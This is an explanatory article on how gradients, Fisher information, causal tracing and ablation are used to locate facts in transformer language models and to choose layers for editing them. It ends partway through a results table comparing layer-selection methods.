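# Gradients and Fisher information as guides to where language models store facts and what an update would require

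## What are gradients and Fisher information, and what does it mean to locate a fact?

Gradients and Fisher information are two measures of how a neural network's output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers compute both to guess which of a large language model's billions of weights hold a particular fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and so which to change when the fact is wrong or out of date. Part of the appeal is that this takes little computation, since one pass forwards through the network and one pass back yields a number for every weight. It is much less clear whether a high number marks the place where the model keeps the fact, partly because people mean different things by "place".

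### Facts and the layers that may store them

A factual association consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A model has the association if it can complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". This is a minimal notion of knowledge, and it covers only the direction from subject to object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model stores the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark separately from the statement that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

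Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, called its hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately. Most searches for stored facts start in the feed-forward layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) states that these layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

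An MLP multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, the same computation is a sum over the layer's units, or neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x·aᵢ) bᵢ

Each aᵢ is a pattern that the input may match, and each bᵢ is a vector that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues called the patterns keys and the added vectors values, by analogy with a lookup table. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the training sentences that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key; one key, for example, responded to text about television shows. But the analogy is loose, because a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least about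 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula and presents the key-value memory as one interpretation of it.

Meng and colleagues prefer a less granular picture. Collect all the activations f(x·aᵢ) into one vector k, and the vectors bᵢ into the columns of a matrix W. The second half of the MLP is then a linear layer,

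v = Wk,

and the whole vector k acts as the key. It encodes the subject, and v carries what the layer supplies about that subject. On this view no single unit need hold the fact. The matrix as a whole maps many keys to many values, and every association shares its weights with others.

### The gradient for one fact

Computing a gradient requires a loss, which is defined using a target answer that the model should make more probable. The usual loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target given the prompt. The gradient is the rate at which L changes with each weight. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

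For the linear layer v = Wk the gradient has a simple form, which *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) derives from the chain rule. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies the j-th entry of k and affects only the i-th entry of v. Let δ be the error signal, the vector of rates δᵢ = ∂L/∂vᵢ at which the loss changes with the layer's output. Then ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢkⱼ, or for the whole matrix

∂L/∂W = δkᵀ.

This is an outer product, a matrix built from two vectors, so its rank is one. The squares of its entries sum to (Σδᵢ²)(Σkⱼ²), so the size of the gradient is the product of two lengths, ‖δ‖‖k‖. A gradient can therefore be large because the error δ is large or because the input vector k is long, and the length of k may be unrelated to the facts the model stores.

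The outer product also shows how an update affects other prompts. A training step of size η replaces W with W − ηδkᵀ, which changes the layer's output for any other input q by −η(k·q)δ. The step therefore shifts the output for every prompt whose input vector overlaps with k, in the same direction and in proportion to the overlap. If a model represents the Louvre much as it represents the Eiffel Tower, a training step on a fact about the tower will also shift its answers about the museum.

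The gradient for a prompt of n tokens is the sum Σₜ δₜkₜᵀ, where kₜ is the input at token t and δₜ is the error there. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens* that its rank is at most n. In the last layer the rank is one, because the loss depends only on the prediction at the final token. The squared size of the sum is Σₜₛ (δₜ·δₛ)(kₜ·kₛ), not simply a product of squared lengths as it is for a single token. Tokens with similar inputs reinforce one another when their errors are also similar and cancel when their errors are opposed.

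The error signal starts at the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Katz and colleagues give the error at each token's logit as p, the token's probability, or p − 1 if the token is the target. The backward pass then carries this error down through the layers.

The gradient for a fact depends heavily on which answer the loss uses as its target, so anyone who reports that gradient should also name the target. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt about the Space Needle. If the target is "Seattle", the old answer, the error at its logit is −0.077. When the target is changed to "Paris" to install a false fact, the error at the "Paris" logit is at least 0.923 in size, because at most 0.077 of the probability is left for "Paris". The starting error is therefore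 about twelve times as large, with the same prompt and weights.

### Fisher information

A gradient describes how the loss on one answer responds to the weights. Fisher information describes how the model's whole distribution over answers responds. Write g(x, y) for the gradient of log p(y | x), the log-probability of answer y after prompt x, with respect to all the weights. Over N prompts the Fisher information matrix is

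F = (1/N) Σₙ E[ g(xₙ, y) g(xₙ, y)ᵀ ], with y drawn from the model's own distribution p(y | xₙ).

Some papers take the sum over prompts instead of the average, which changes only the scale. What the matrix buys is an estimate of how much a change to the weights would alter the model's behaviour. The standard yardstick for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the expansion for a small change u in the weights:

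KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu.

The expansion has no constant term, because the divergence is zero when u = 0. It has no first-order term, because zero is the lowest value the divergence can take and the slope at a minimum is zero. The first remaining term is the second-order one, whose curvature is F. Martens notes that this term is the same whichever of the two distributions comes first. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions, mainly that the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that the change does not make impossible answers possible. The change must also be small. Swapping "Seattle" for "Paris" takes one probability from near one to near zero, which is far too large a change for the formula to be guaranteed accurate.

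The full matrix is out of reach for a language model. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with seven billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them. Most work keeps the diagonal Fisher, one score per weight, and gives up the entries that record how weights act together. Most work also makes a second substitution. In place of answers drawn from the model it uses the answers that came with the data, which gives the empirical Fisher:

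F̂ = (1/N) Σₙ g(xₙ, yₙ) g(xₙ, yₙ)ᵀ, with yₙ the given answer.

Both shortcuts together leave a very simple score for the j-th weight θⱼ,

F̂ⱼⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log p(yₙ | xₙ) / ∂θⱼ)²,

the average of its squared gradients. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, describe this diagonal empirical version as the standard choice where people want a measure of a parameter's importance, and put its popularity down to lower computing costs.

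Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sampled estimate of the Fisher, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) stress in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. A sampled estimate would use answers produced by the model, whereas the empirical Fisher takes yₙ from the data. The two matrices are close only if the model's distribution is close to the one behind the data. Usage also varies between papers. Kunstner and colleagues note that authors nearer to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix F above, which uses the model's own answers, because its prompts are samples. Li and colleagues, for convenience, drop all the prefixes and call the diagonal empirical version "the Fisher". When a paper on language models uses the term, it therefore helps to check whether the answers came from the model or the data.

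### A model with one logit

To illustrate the difference, suppose that a prompt has one right answer, that we treat all the wrong answers as a single outcome, and that one logit z determines the probability of the right answer, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With the right answer as the target, the loss is −log p and its slope in z is p − 1, so the gradient has size 1 − p. The empirical Fisher is the square of that slope, (1 − p)². The true Fisher averages the squared slope over the answers the model would give. The squared slope is (1 − p)² for the right answer, which the model gives with probability p, and p² for a wrong one, which it gives with probability 1 − p. The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

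| Probability of the right answer, p | Size of gradient, 1 − p | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² | True Fisher, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

For a weight lower in the network that changes the logit at a rate c, the gradient is multiplied by c and both Fisher scores by c². Martens gives the general form, in which the Fisher matrix combines the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights with the Fisher information of the output distribution.

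Grouping the wrong answers together does not distort the size of the error at the logits much. With a full vocabulary, the squared length of that error is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong tokens, and that sum cannot exceed (1 − p)². The length therefore lies between 1 − p, which it approaches when there are many wrong tokens and each is unlikely, and about 1.4 times that, when one wrong token has all the remaining probability. The toy model leaves out everything below the logits, including the length of k.

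### Where information passes during recall

Saying that a fact is "located" somewhere in a model can mean that information passes through that place when the model recalls the fact, that damage there destroys the fact, or that an edit there changes it. Researchers test each meaning with a different experiment.

For the path of recall the usual experiment is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model reads a factual prompt, gives the right answer, and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times the normal variation of such vectors, so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about. The third run repeats the corruption but puts one saved state back, at a single token and layer, and lets the rest of the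 computation proceed from there. If the right answer returns, that state was carrying what the answer needed. The indirect effect of a state is the gain in the answer's probability,

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted),

and the total effect is P(clean) − P(corrupted). In the Space Needle example of Hase and colleagues, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so there is plenty to restore. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of the lost probability that came back, which makes different models comparable.

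Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average. When they restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately at that token, the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and attention at only 1.6. As expected, a second site appeared in the top layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They then froze the MLPs in their corrupted condition and repeated the tracing. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer brought the answer back, which suggests that these states act through the MLPs above them.

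Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same two sites in two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found them in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order rather than from left to right, though the early peak was weaker and more spread out in those models.

Two features of the procedure limit what it can establish about weights. First, restoring the MLP output of one layer has little effect, so experimenters restore a run of neighbouring layers together (Hase and colleagues use five by default), which locates an effect only to within about that many layers. Second, they restore activations, which are vectors computed for one prompt, rather than weights. If the vectors a weight matrix produces matter, the matrix is on the path to the model's answer, but so is everything that helped produce its input.

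### Which weights destroy the fact when damaged

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained a mask that could switch off individual weights in the upper half of the layers in GPT-2 models. They aimed to remove as few weights as possible while making the model fail on a chosen set of facts but keep its other relational knowledge and its general command of language.

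The masks covered about 1.4% of the eligible weights on average. For facts drawn from WordNet, a database of word meanings, removing those weights raised the model's perplexity on the chosen facts by 591, while perplexity on other facts fell by only 0.2. (Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer.) Removing the same share of weights at random raised perplexity by 24 on the chosen facts and 15 on the others, so the mask had picked out weights that mattered specifically for the chosen facts. But each target set held between 11 and 40 associations on a common theme, such as "fruit" or "location", and the experiment does not isolate the weights for any single association.

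Damaging a weight can show whether the model needs it to produce a fact, but that is only a rough guide to whether the weight stores the fact. For example, removing a weight that helps the model recognise the subject's name would also destroy the fact. Requiring other knowledge to survive is meant to rule out such weights, but it works only when the test includes knowledge that depends on them.

### Where an edit succeeds

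Locate-then-edit methods choose a layer or a set of weights and then change only those to install a new fact. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes the process in three stages: causal tracing to find a position, a search for the layer output that would make the model give the new answer, and an update that makes the weights produce that output. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, is the standard example. It takes the second MLP matrix W in one middle layer and reads off the key k at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. With all weights frozen, it uses gradient descent to find an output v′ that yields the new object, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. It then sets

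W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which guarantees W′k = v′. The change is an outer product, like a gradient step at one token. The difference lies in C, a matrix that summarises the keys the layer receives on ordinary text: its inverse turns the update away from directions that many other keys share, and so reduces the leak described earlier. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built on ROME, solves for many facts at once by least squares and spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits to that model it gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, managed 21.0%.

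Getting the new answer to the prompt that was edited is the easy part, and three measures have become usual. Edit success, or efficacy, asks whether the model gives the new object on the original prompt. Generalisation asks the same on paraphrases. Locality, also known as specificity, is how far the edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 false statements, CounterFact, to test all of these. Its locality test is a hard one, since it uses neighbouring subjects for which the old object is true and should stay true. Their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, show why one measure is not enough:

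| | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning teaches the model every new fact but makes it get neighbouring facts wrong. Fine-tuning with a limit mostly preserves the neighbouring facts, but the model learns the wording more than the fact. The locality column is meaningful only when compared with the score before editing, because an unedited model already gets about a fifth of the neighbouring facts wrong.

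Papers also define a successful edit differently. Under CounterFact's original scoring, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. This standard is lenient, since an edit would pass even if the new object had a probability of only 2% and the old one 1%. Hase and colleagues measure the gain in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain, (p′ − p)/(1 − p), where p and p′ are its probabilities before and after the edit. Park and Jo require the model to generate the new object.

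A successful edit at a site shows that a change there can override the fact, but not that the fact was stored there before, since a new association written in one layer may outweigh an old one left intact in another. Hase and colleagues argued that the best place to edit need not be the place that tracing picks out. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones without matching them exactly, and they chose their layers by trying them.

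None of the three experiments provides a known correct location to check against. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary models come with no record of which weights encode what, and that testing one attribution method against another is circular because it measures only whether the two agree. They therefore built models in which the locations are known. They split the profiles of 1,200 invented people into six groups and allowed training on each group's text to change only a preset 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random and different for each group. For facts that a model learned in ordinary training, researchers still have to judge a gradient or Fisher score by tracing, damage or editing.

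## How have gradients been used to find the neurons and layers tied to a fact?

A gradient has one entry for every weight in the model, too many to use individually, so researchers combine the entries into scores for larger units such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. They also have to choose which answer to compute the gradient for. The gradient for the model's current answer shows which weights that answer is sensitive to, while the gradient for a new answer shows which weights, if changed, would make the new answer more likely fastest. Two methods that use different answers can therefore identify different units for the same fact, and both can be right.

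### Single neurons

The oldest of these methods scores one neuron at a time. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an early transformer that fills in a masked word and has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. They computed the gradient of the correct answer's probability P with respect to a neuron's activation w, instead of the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight.

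A plain gradient can miss important neurons here. In the one-logit model, the probability changes with the logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 when p = 0.99, so the neurons behind a well-known fact could all have tiny gradients. Dai and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral starting point. They move the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and compute

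Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα ≈ (w̄/20) Σₘ P′(mw̄/20), with m running from 1 to 20.

Because only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0). The score therefore estimates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero.

Some high-scoring neurons may be tied to grammar or wording instead of the fact. To filter them out, Dai and colleagues score each fact with several differently worded prompts, about nine on average. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the top score. They then keep only the neurons shared by a set percentage of the prompts, initially 70%. This leaves an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but that figure mostly reflects how they set the percentage, which they adjusted until the average for each relation lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative.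 Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09, so some of the neurons probably serve a relation, such as "capital of", more than any one fact.

When Dai and colleagues set the activations of a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 29.03% of its original value. When they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference (−1.47% and −1.27%). The fall is largely expected, because the score used to choose the neurons already estimates the effect of silencing each one. The rise is better evidence, because the score covers only activations from zero up to the normal level. On new text from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 for passages that mentioned both the subject and the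 object, and 0.019 for passages that mentioned only the subject.

Editing facts through these neurons worked less well. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors bᵢ of a fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they made the same edit to random neurons.

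### Do paraphrases lead to the same neurons?

The filter assumes that different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They listed the neurons for each paraphrase separately and computed a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two paraphrases) / (neurons found for any paraphrase).

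This measure is generous because a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of nine paraphrases. Even so, 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b fell below the consistency threshold under all three localisation methods tested, compared with 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in LLaMA2-7b. The percentages depend on the threshold (another rule gave 70% for LLaMA3-8b), but the scores were low everywhere. Facts below the threshold in LLaMA3-8b averaged 0.03, and even the "consistent" facts averaged less than 0.2.

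Noise in the scores could explain part of this. At least two of the three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement does not rule out a shared error. But Chen and colleagues also found the problem when they edited the model. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, they erased the weights of the neurons found with one prompt. The erasure scored 0.34 on that prompt and 0.04 on paraphrases. Erasing the neurons found with any of the paraphrases raised the paraphrase score to 0.40, but locality fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and the model's perplexity on ordinary text roughly doubled. They concluded that for most facts these neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact.

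One response is to build the disagreement into the score. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, compute integrated gradients for several paraphrases and give each neuron the score

s = α₁ × mean − α₂ × standard deviation,

where α₁ and α₂ are adjustable weights. A neuron ranks highly only if it matters for most wordings. They then repeat the calculation across seven languages, with the aim of finding neurons that serve the fact in all of them. They also replace the zero starting point, on the grounds that a silent neuron can still carry information. Their path starts from values that the model produces when one token of the prompt is blank. When they went back to a single wording per fact, silencing or doubling the chosen neurons had only 82.5% to 86.5% of the effect it had under the full method, depending on the model. So the paraphrases help, though by less than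 one might expect if single-prompt lists were mostly noise.

### Weights behind a memorised paragraph

The methods described so far take gradients with respect to activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) took gradients with respect to the weights, and studied whole paragraphs instead of facts. They gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs, which count as memorised. For 12,422 other paragraphs, it made a mistake within about the first ten tokens. The target for both groups is the true continuation, which for a memorised paragraph is also the model's own output.

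Stoehr and colleagues scored each component of each layer, such as one attention head's value matrix or one MLP matrix, by the largest absolute gradient among its weights. Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected when the model already gives the target a high probability, but the lower layers accounted for a larger share of the gradient than they did for other paragraphs. The value matrix of one attention head near the bottom of the network (head 2 in layer 1, both counted from zero) stood out. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, and they suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking it up.

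To test the scores, they tried to make the model forget memorised paragraphs without changing its behaviour on other text. Their objective rewards a higher loss on a memorised paragraph and penalises any KL divergence from the original model's predictions on other paragraphs. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients on this objective and trained only those for ten steps. This made the model forget more of the memorised text, and change less on other text, than training all the weights did. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not achieve the aim at all.

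However, the comparison paragraphs do not affect which weights are selected. The KL divergence has zero gradient at the original weights, so the gradient used for selection comes entirely from the memorised text. The comparison paragraphs matter only after the first step has changed the weights, when the KL divergence limits how much the model's predictions on those paragraphs change.

The result also comes from one small model, and patching activations between prompts instead pointed to other components. Reciting a paragraph may rely on different components from recalling where the Eiffel Tower is. If both rely on the same ones, methods that search only the MLPs would miss an important attention head.

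### Tokens and layers with large gradients

An editor who uses ROME does not need a list of neurons or weights, only a layer and a token at which to read the key. Feigenbaum, Arpit and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Arbitrary Propositions in LLMs without Subject Labels*, designed Gradient Tracing to find both with a single backward pass. They wanted to edit statements such as "Chris Evans portrayed Captain America in the MCU", which do not divide neatly into a subject, a relation and an object. They ask the model whether a statement is true or false, and define the loss as

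L = 1 − P(desired answer) + P(undesired answer).

So the target combines the new answer with the old one. The method scores the MLP at each token and layer by the norm (length) of its gradient and returns the location with the largest norm.

In practice, Feigenbaum and colleagues used the gradient only to choose the token. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model with 32 layers, the gradient norm fell almost steadily with depth, so choosing the layer with the largest norm would nearly always have meant choosing the first. They got their best results by measuring the gradient in the first layer and editing the third or fourth, which they settled on by trial. Causal tracing had placed the main site closer to the middle of the network. The gradient norm at one token is ‖δ‖‖k‖, so a steady trend across layers may just reflect the scale of these vectors and is weak evidence that the first layer holds the most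 facts.

On true and false statements that Feigenbaum and colleagues derived from CounterFact, the largest gradient fell on a token of the subject in about 92% of cases. Editing at the token with the largest gradient, using a variant of ROME, earned overall scores of 87.8 and 88.5 out of 100 on the two versions of the dataset, compared with 90.1 and 90.5 when the subject was supplied. When the largest gradient fell outside the subject, the edit still changed the answer to the original statement but carried over to only about half of the paraphrases. Earlier tokens of the subject worked about as well as the last one when they had the largest gradient, although causal tracing had not found them important.

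SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model) chooses one layer for a whole dataset, without also choosing a token. In *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers*, Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2024) collect questions that a model gets wrong and use the corrected answers as targets. They take the absolute gradient of every weight, average it over each column of a weight matrix, and then average over the columns of a layer. They edit the layer with the highest average using MEND, the method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, in which a small trained network turns a gradient into a weight change.

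MEND alone edited three hand-picked layers. On a fact-checking dataset, SaLEM matched MEND's accuracy of 0.99 by editing one layer, and needed 45,000 training steps instead of 55,000. It also did less damage to answers that should have stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this was because it made fewer edits, but a version of SaLEM that edited three layers did equally little damage on that dataset. They also report slightly better generalisation than ROME on CounterFact, 0.967 against 0.964. SaLEM and ROME differ in both the editing procedure and the layer edited, so the comparison does not show which one accounts for the improvement.

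### Layer Gradient Analysis

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compare layers with the editing procedure held fixed, and propose a score that uses the old and the new answer separately. For each fact i and each layer L, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on the old answer and hᵢ the gradient of the loss on the new answer, both restricted to the weights of that layer. Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA) gives the layer the score

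S(L) = Σᵢ gᵢ · hᵢ

and selects the layer with the highest score. The sum runs over a small sample of facts, about a tenth of each dataset, and the selected layer then serves for all the rest. The formula comes from research on training data, where the inner product of two examples' gradients estimates how much training on one would help with the other.

Datta and colleagues consider only MLP layers. They discard any layer whose score is an outlier, which by default means more than one interquartile range outside the middle half of the scores, and then choose the layer with the highest remaining score.

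| Method | Target | Quantity scored | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | Correct answer | Integrated gradient of its probability, for each neuron | A few neurons for each fact |
| Stoehr and colleagues | True continuation of a paragraph | Absolute gradient of each weight, and the largest in each component | A ranking of components, and the top 0.1% of weights |
| Gradient Tracing | New and old answer in one loss | Gradient norm of the MLP at each token and layer | A token for each statement, with the layer set by trial |
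| SaLEM | New answer | Mean absolute gradient of each layer | A layer for each dataset |
| LGA | Old and new answer, in two losses | Inner product of the two gradients, summed over facts | A layer for each model and dataset |

### Why should agreement between the gradients mark a good layer?

The inner product equals ‖g‖‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients g and h, so it is large when both are long and point the same way. Datta and colleagues give a reason for wanting each gradient to be long, but neither reason explains why the two should point the same way. Stoehr and colleagues had made a model forget text by training the weights that had large gradients, which suggests that the old answer is easy to remove where g is large. Earlier work on fine-tuning had chosen layers by the size of the gradient for the new task, which suggests choosing places where h is large.

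A training step of size η towards the new answer changes the layer's weights by −ηh, which changes the loss on the old answer by about −η(g · h). A positive score therefore means that training on the new answer also makes the old answer more probable. This makes agreement an odd thing for an editor to look for, since someone replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" would presumably want "Seattle" to become less probable.

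The two errors oppose each other at the logits, where their inner product is negative. In the Space Needle example, the error at the "Seattle" logit is −0.077 when "Seattle" is the target and 0.923 when "Paris" is, so their product is −0.071. The "Paris" logit adds zero or less, and all the other tokens together add at most 0.077², or 0.006. The inner product is therefore −0.065 or lower.

The similarity between the two gradients can change sign lower in the network. Suppose a layer affects "Seattle" and "Paris" almost identically, perhaps because it promotes city names in general. Any change there that raises the probability of one answer also raises the other's, so the two gradients agree. High agreement might then mark layers that determine what kind of answer the model gives, which may not be the layers that distinguish one city from another. The gradients for longer answers can also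 agree because the answers share words. The chosen layer may still be a good place to edit, but these possibilities make it hard to tell from the score where the old fact is stored.

Datta and colleagues also offer a formal argument, which concerns the size of the update. Suppose an edit has to lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount ε. To a first approximation, the weight change Δ must satisfy h · Δ = −ε, and the smallest change that does so lies along h and has length

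‖Δ‖ = ε/‖h‖.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so for a single fact S ≤ ‖g‖‖h‖. If G is the largest ‖g‖ in any layer, it follows that ‖h‖ ≥ S/G, and hence, for positive scores,

‖Δ‖ ≤ εG/S.

A higher score means a lower upper bound on the size of the update that the edit requires. Datta and colleagues argue that a smaller update should preserve more of the model's other knowledge.

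The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the score very well. The first formula gives the exact size of the smallest update, which depends only on h. The layer with the largest gradient for the new answer therefore needs the smallest update, regardless of the gradient for the old answer. Replacing the exact value with a ceiling can reverse the ranking. Suppose one layer has ‖h‖ = 10, ‖g‖ = 1 and cos θ = 0.1, for a score of 1, and another has ‖h‖ = 2, ‖g‖ = 2 and cos θ = 0.9, for a score of 3.6. LGA selects the second layer, where the smallest sufficient update is five times as large.

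It is a further assumption that a small update will preserve the model's other knowledge. Updates also affect prompts with similar inputs, so a small change along a widely shared direction may do more harm than a large one along a rare direction. Fisher-based selection is meant to take this harm into account. And if the largest scores are supposed to indicate where the smallest updates are enough, it is strange to discard the highest-scoring outliers.

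Datta and colleagues used WikiBio, a dataset of biographical sentences, to test whether the old answer's gradient helps in practice. They compared LGA with a version that ranks layers by ‖h‖ alone, the ranking that the formal argument supports. The two versions gave identical results on every measure for LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, but on GPT-2 XL the full method did better, scoring 0.733 overall against 0.494. Datta and colleagues cite the average improvement over SaLEM, 13.3% for the full method and 1.6% for the reduced one, as evidence that the interaction between the two gradients matters. The difference between those averages comes entirely from GPT-2 XL, so the evidence is limited to one model on one dataset.

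### Golden layers

Choosing one layer for a whole dataset makes sense only if the same layer works for all its facts. To test this, Datta and colleagues edited every fact in five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the dataset, which they call a golden layer. They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

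The paper's text lists five of the 15 combinations as having no statistically significant gap: GPT-2 XL on ZSRE (a question-answering dataset), LLaMA2-7B on ZSRE and WikiCounterfact, and Gemma3-12B on WikiCounterfact and CounterFact. The results table also marks a sixth, LLaMA2-7B on CounterFact, where the scores were 1.0000 and 0.9995.

The size of the gaps matters more than how many are significant, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial gap significant. The comparison also favours the layers chosen fact by fact, because Datta and colleagues picked each one after seeing how every layer had done on that fact. Even so, the gap never exceeded 0.024 on ZSRE, CounterFact and WikiRecent. It was largest on WikiBio, where the golden layer scored 0.826 in GPT-2 XL and 0.854 in Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.890 and 0.930 for the layers chosen fact by fact. For most purposes, then, an editor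 loses little by using one layer for every fact.

Many layers do almost as well as the best one, so we can't conclude that the facts are all in that layer. In Gemma3-12B, for example, editing CounterFact at layer 35 gave a rewrite accuracy of 1.0000, and editing at layer 8 gave 0.9941. The best layer also changes with the measure. For GPT-2 XL on ZSRE, it was layer 19 for rewrite accuracy, layer 17 for paraphrases and layer 47, the last one, for locality. For Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, it was layer 18 for rewrite accuracy and layer 40 for paraphrases.

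Golden layers differ between models but carry over fairly well between datasets. When Datta and colleagues chose the layer using a sample from one dataset and edited facts from another, rewrite accuracy differed by an average of 0.018 from the accuracy with a layer chosen on the dataset being edited. Some losses were larger. On WikiBio, LLaMA2-7B scored 0.840 with the layer chosen on CounterFact and 0.984 with the layer chosen on WikiBio.

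### How well the selected layers edit

On GPT-2 XL, Datta and colleagues compared the layers that LGA, SaLEM and causal tracing select, using three editing methods on four datasets. Their overall score averages the available measures, such as edit success, generalisation and locality, after rescaling each. LGA's layers scored higher than causal tracing's in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, but the average gain was only 1.94%. The average gain over SaLEM was 29.40%. Part of that gap may arise because Mishra and colleagues designed SaLEM to work with MEND, whereas the three editing methods tested belong to the ROME family. On a fifth dataset, WikiRecent, SaLEM's layer did slightly better than LGA's with all three methods.

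On ZSRE, editing at LGA's layer beat the average of three randomly chosen layers by an average of 8.69% across the three models (12.0% for GPT-2 XL, 3.8% for LLaMA2-7B and 10.3% for Gemma3-12B). Causal tracing's layers beat the same random layers by about 6% on average. The test covered only three random layers and one dataset, but it suggests that editing works tolerably well at most layers and that choosing a good one improves results moderately.

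The overall score can also hide a trade. For Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, these were the results with R-ROME:

| Layer chosen by | Rewrite accuracy | Paraphrases | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
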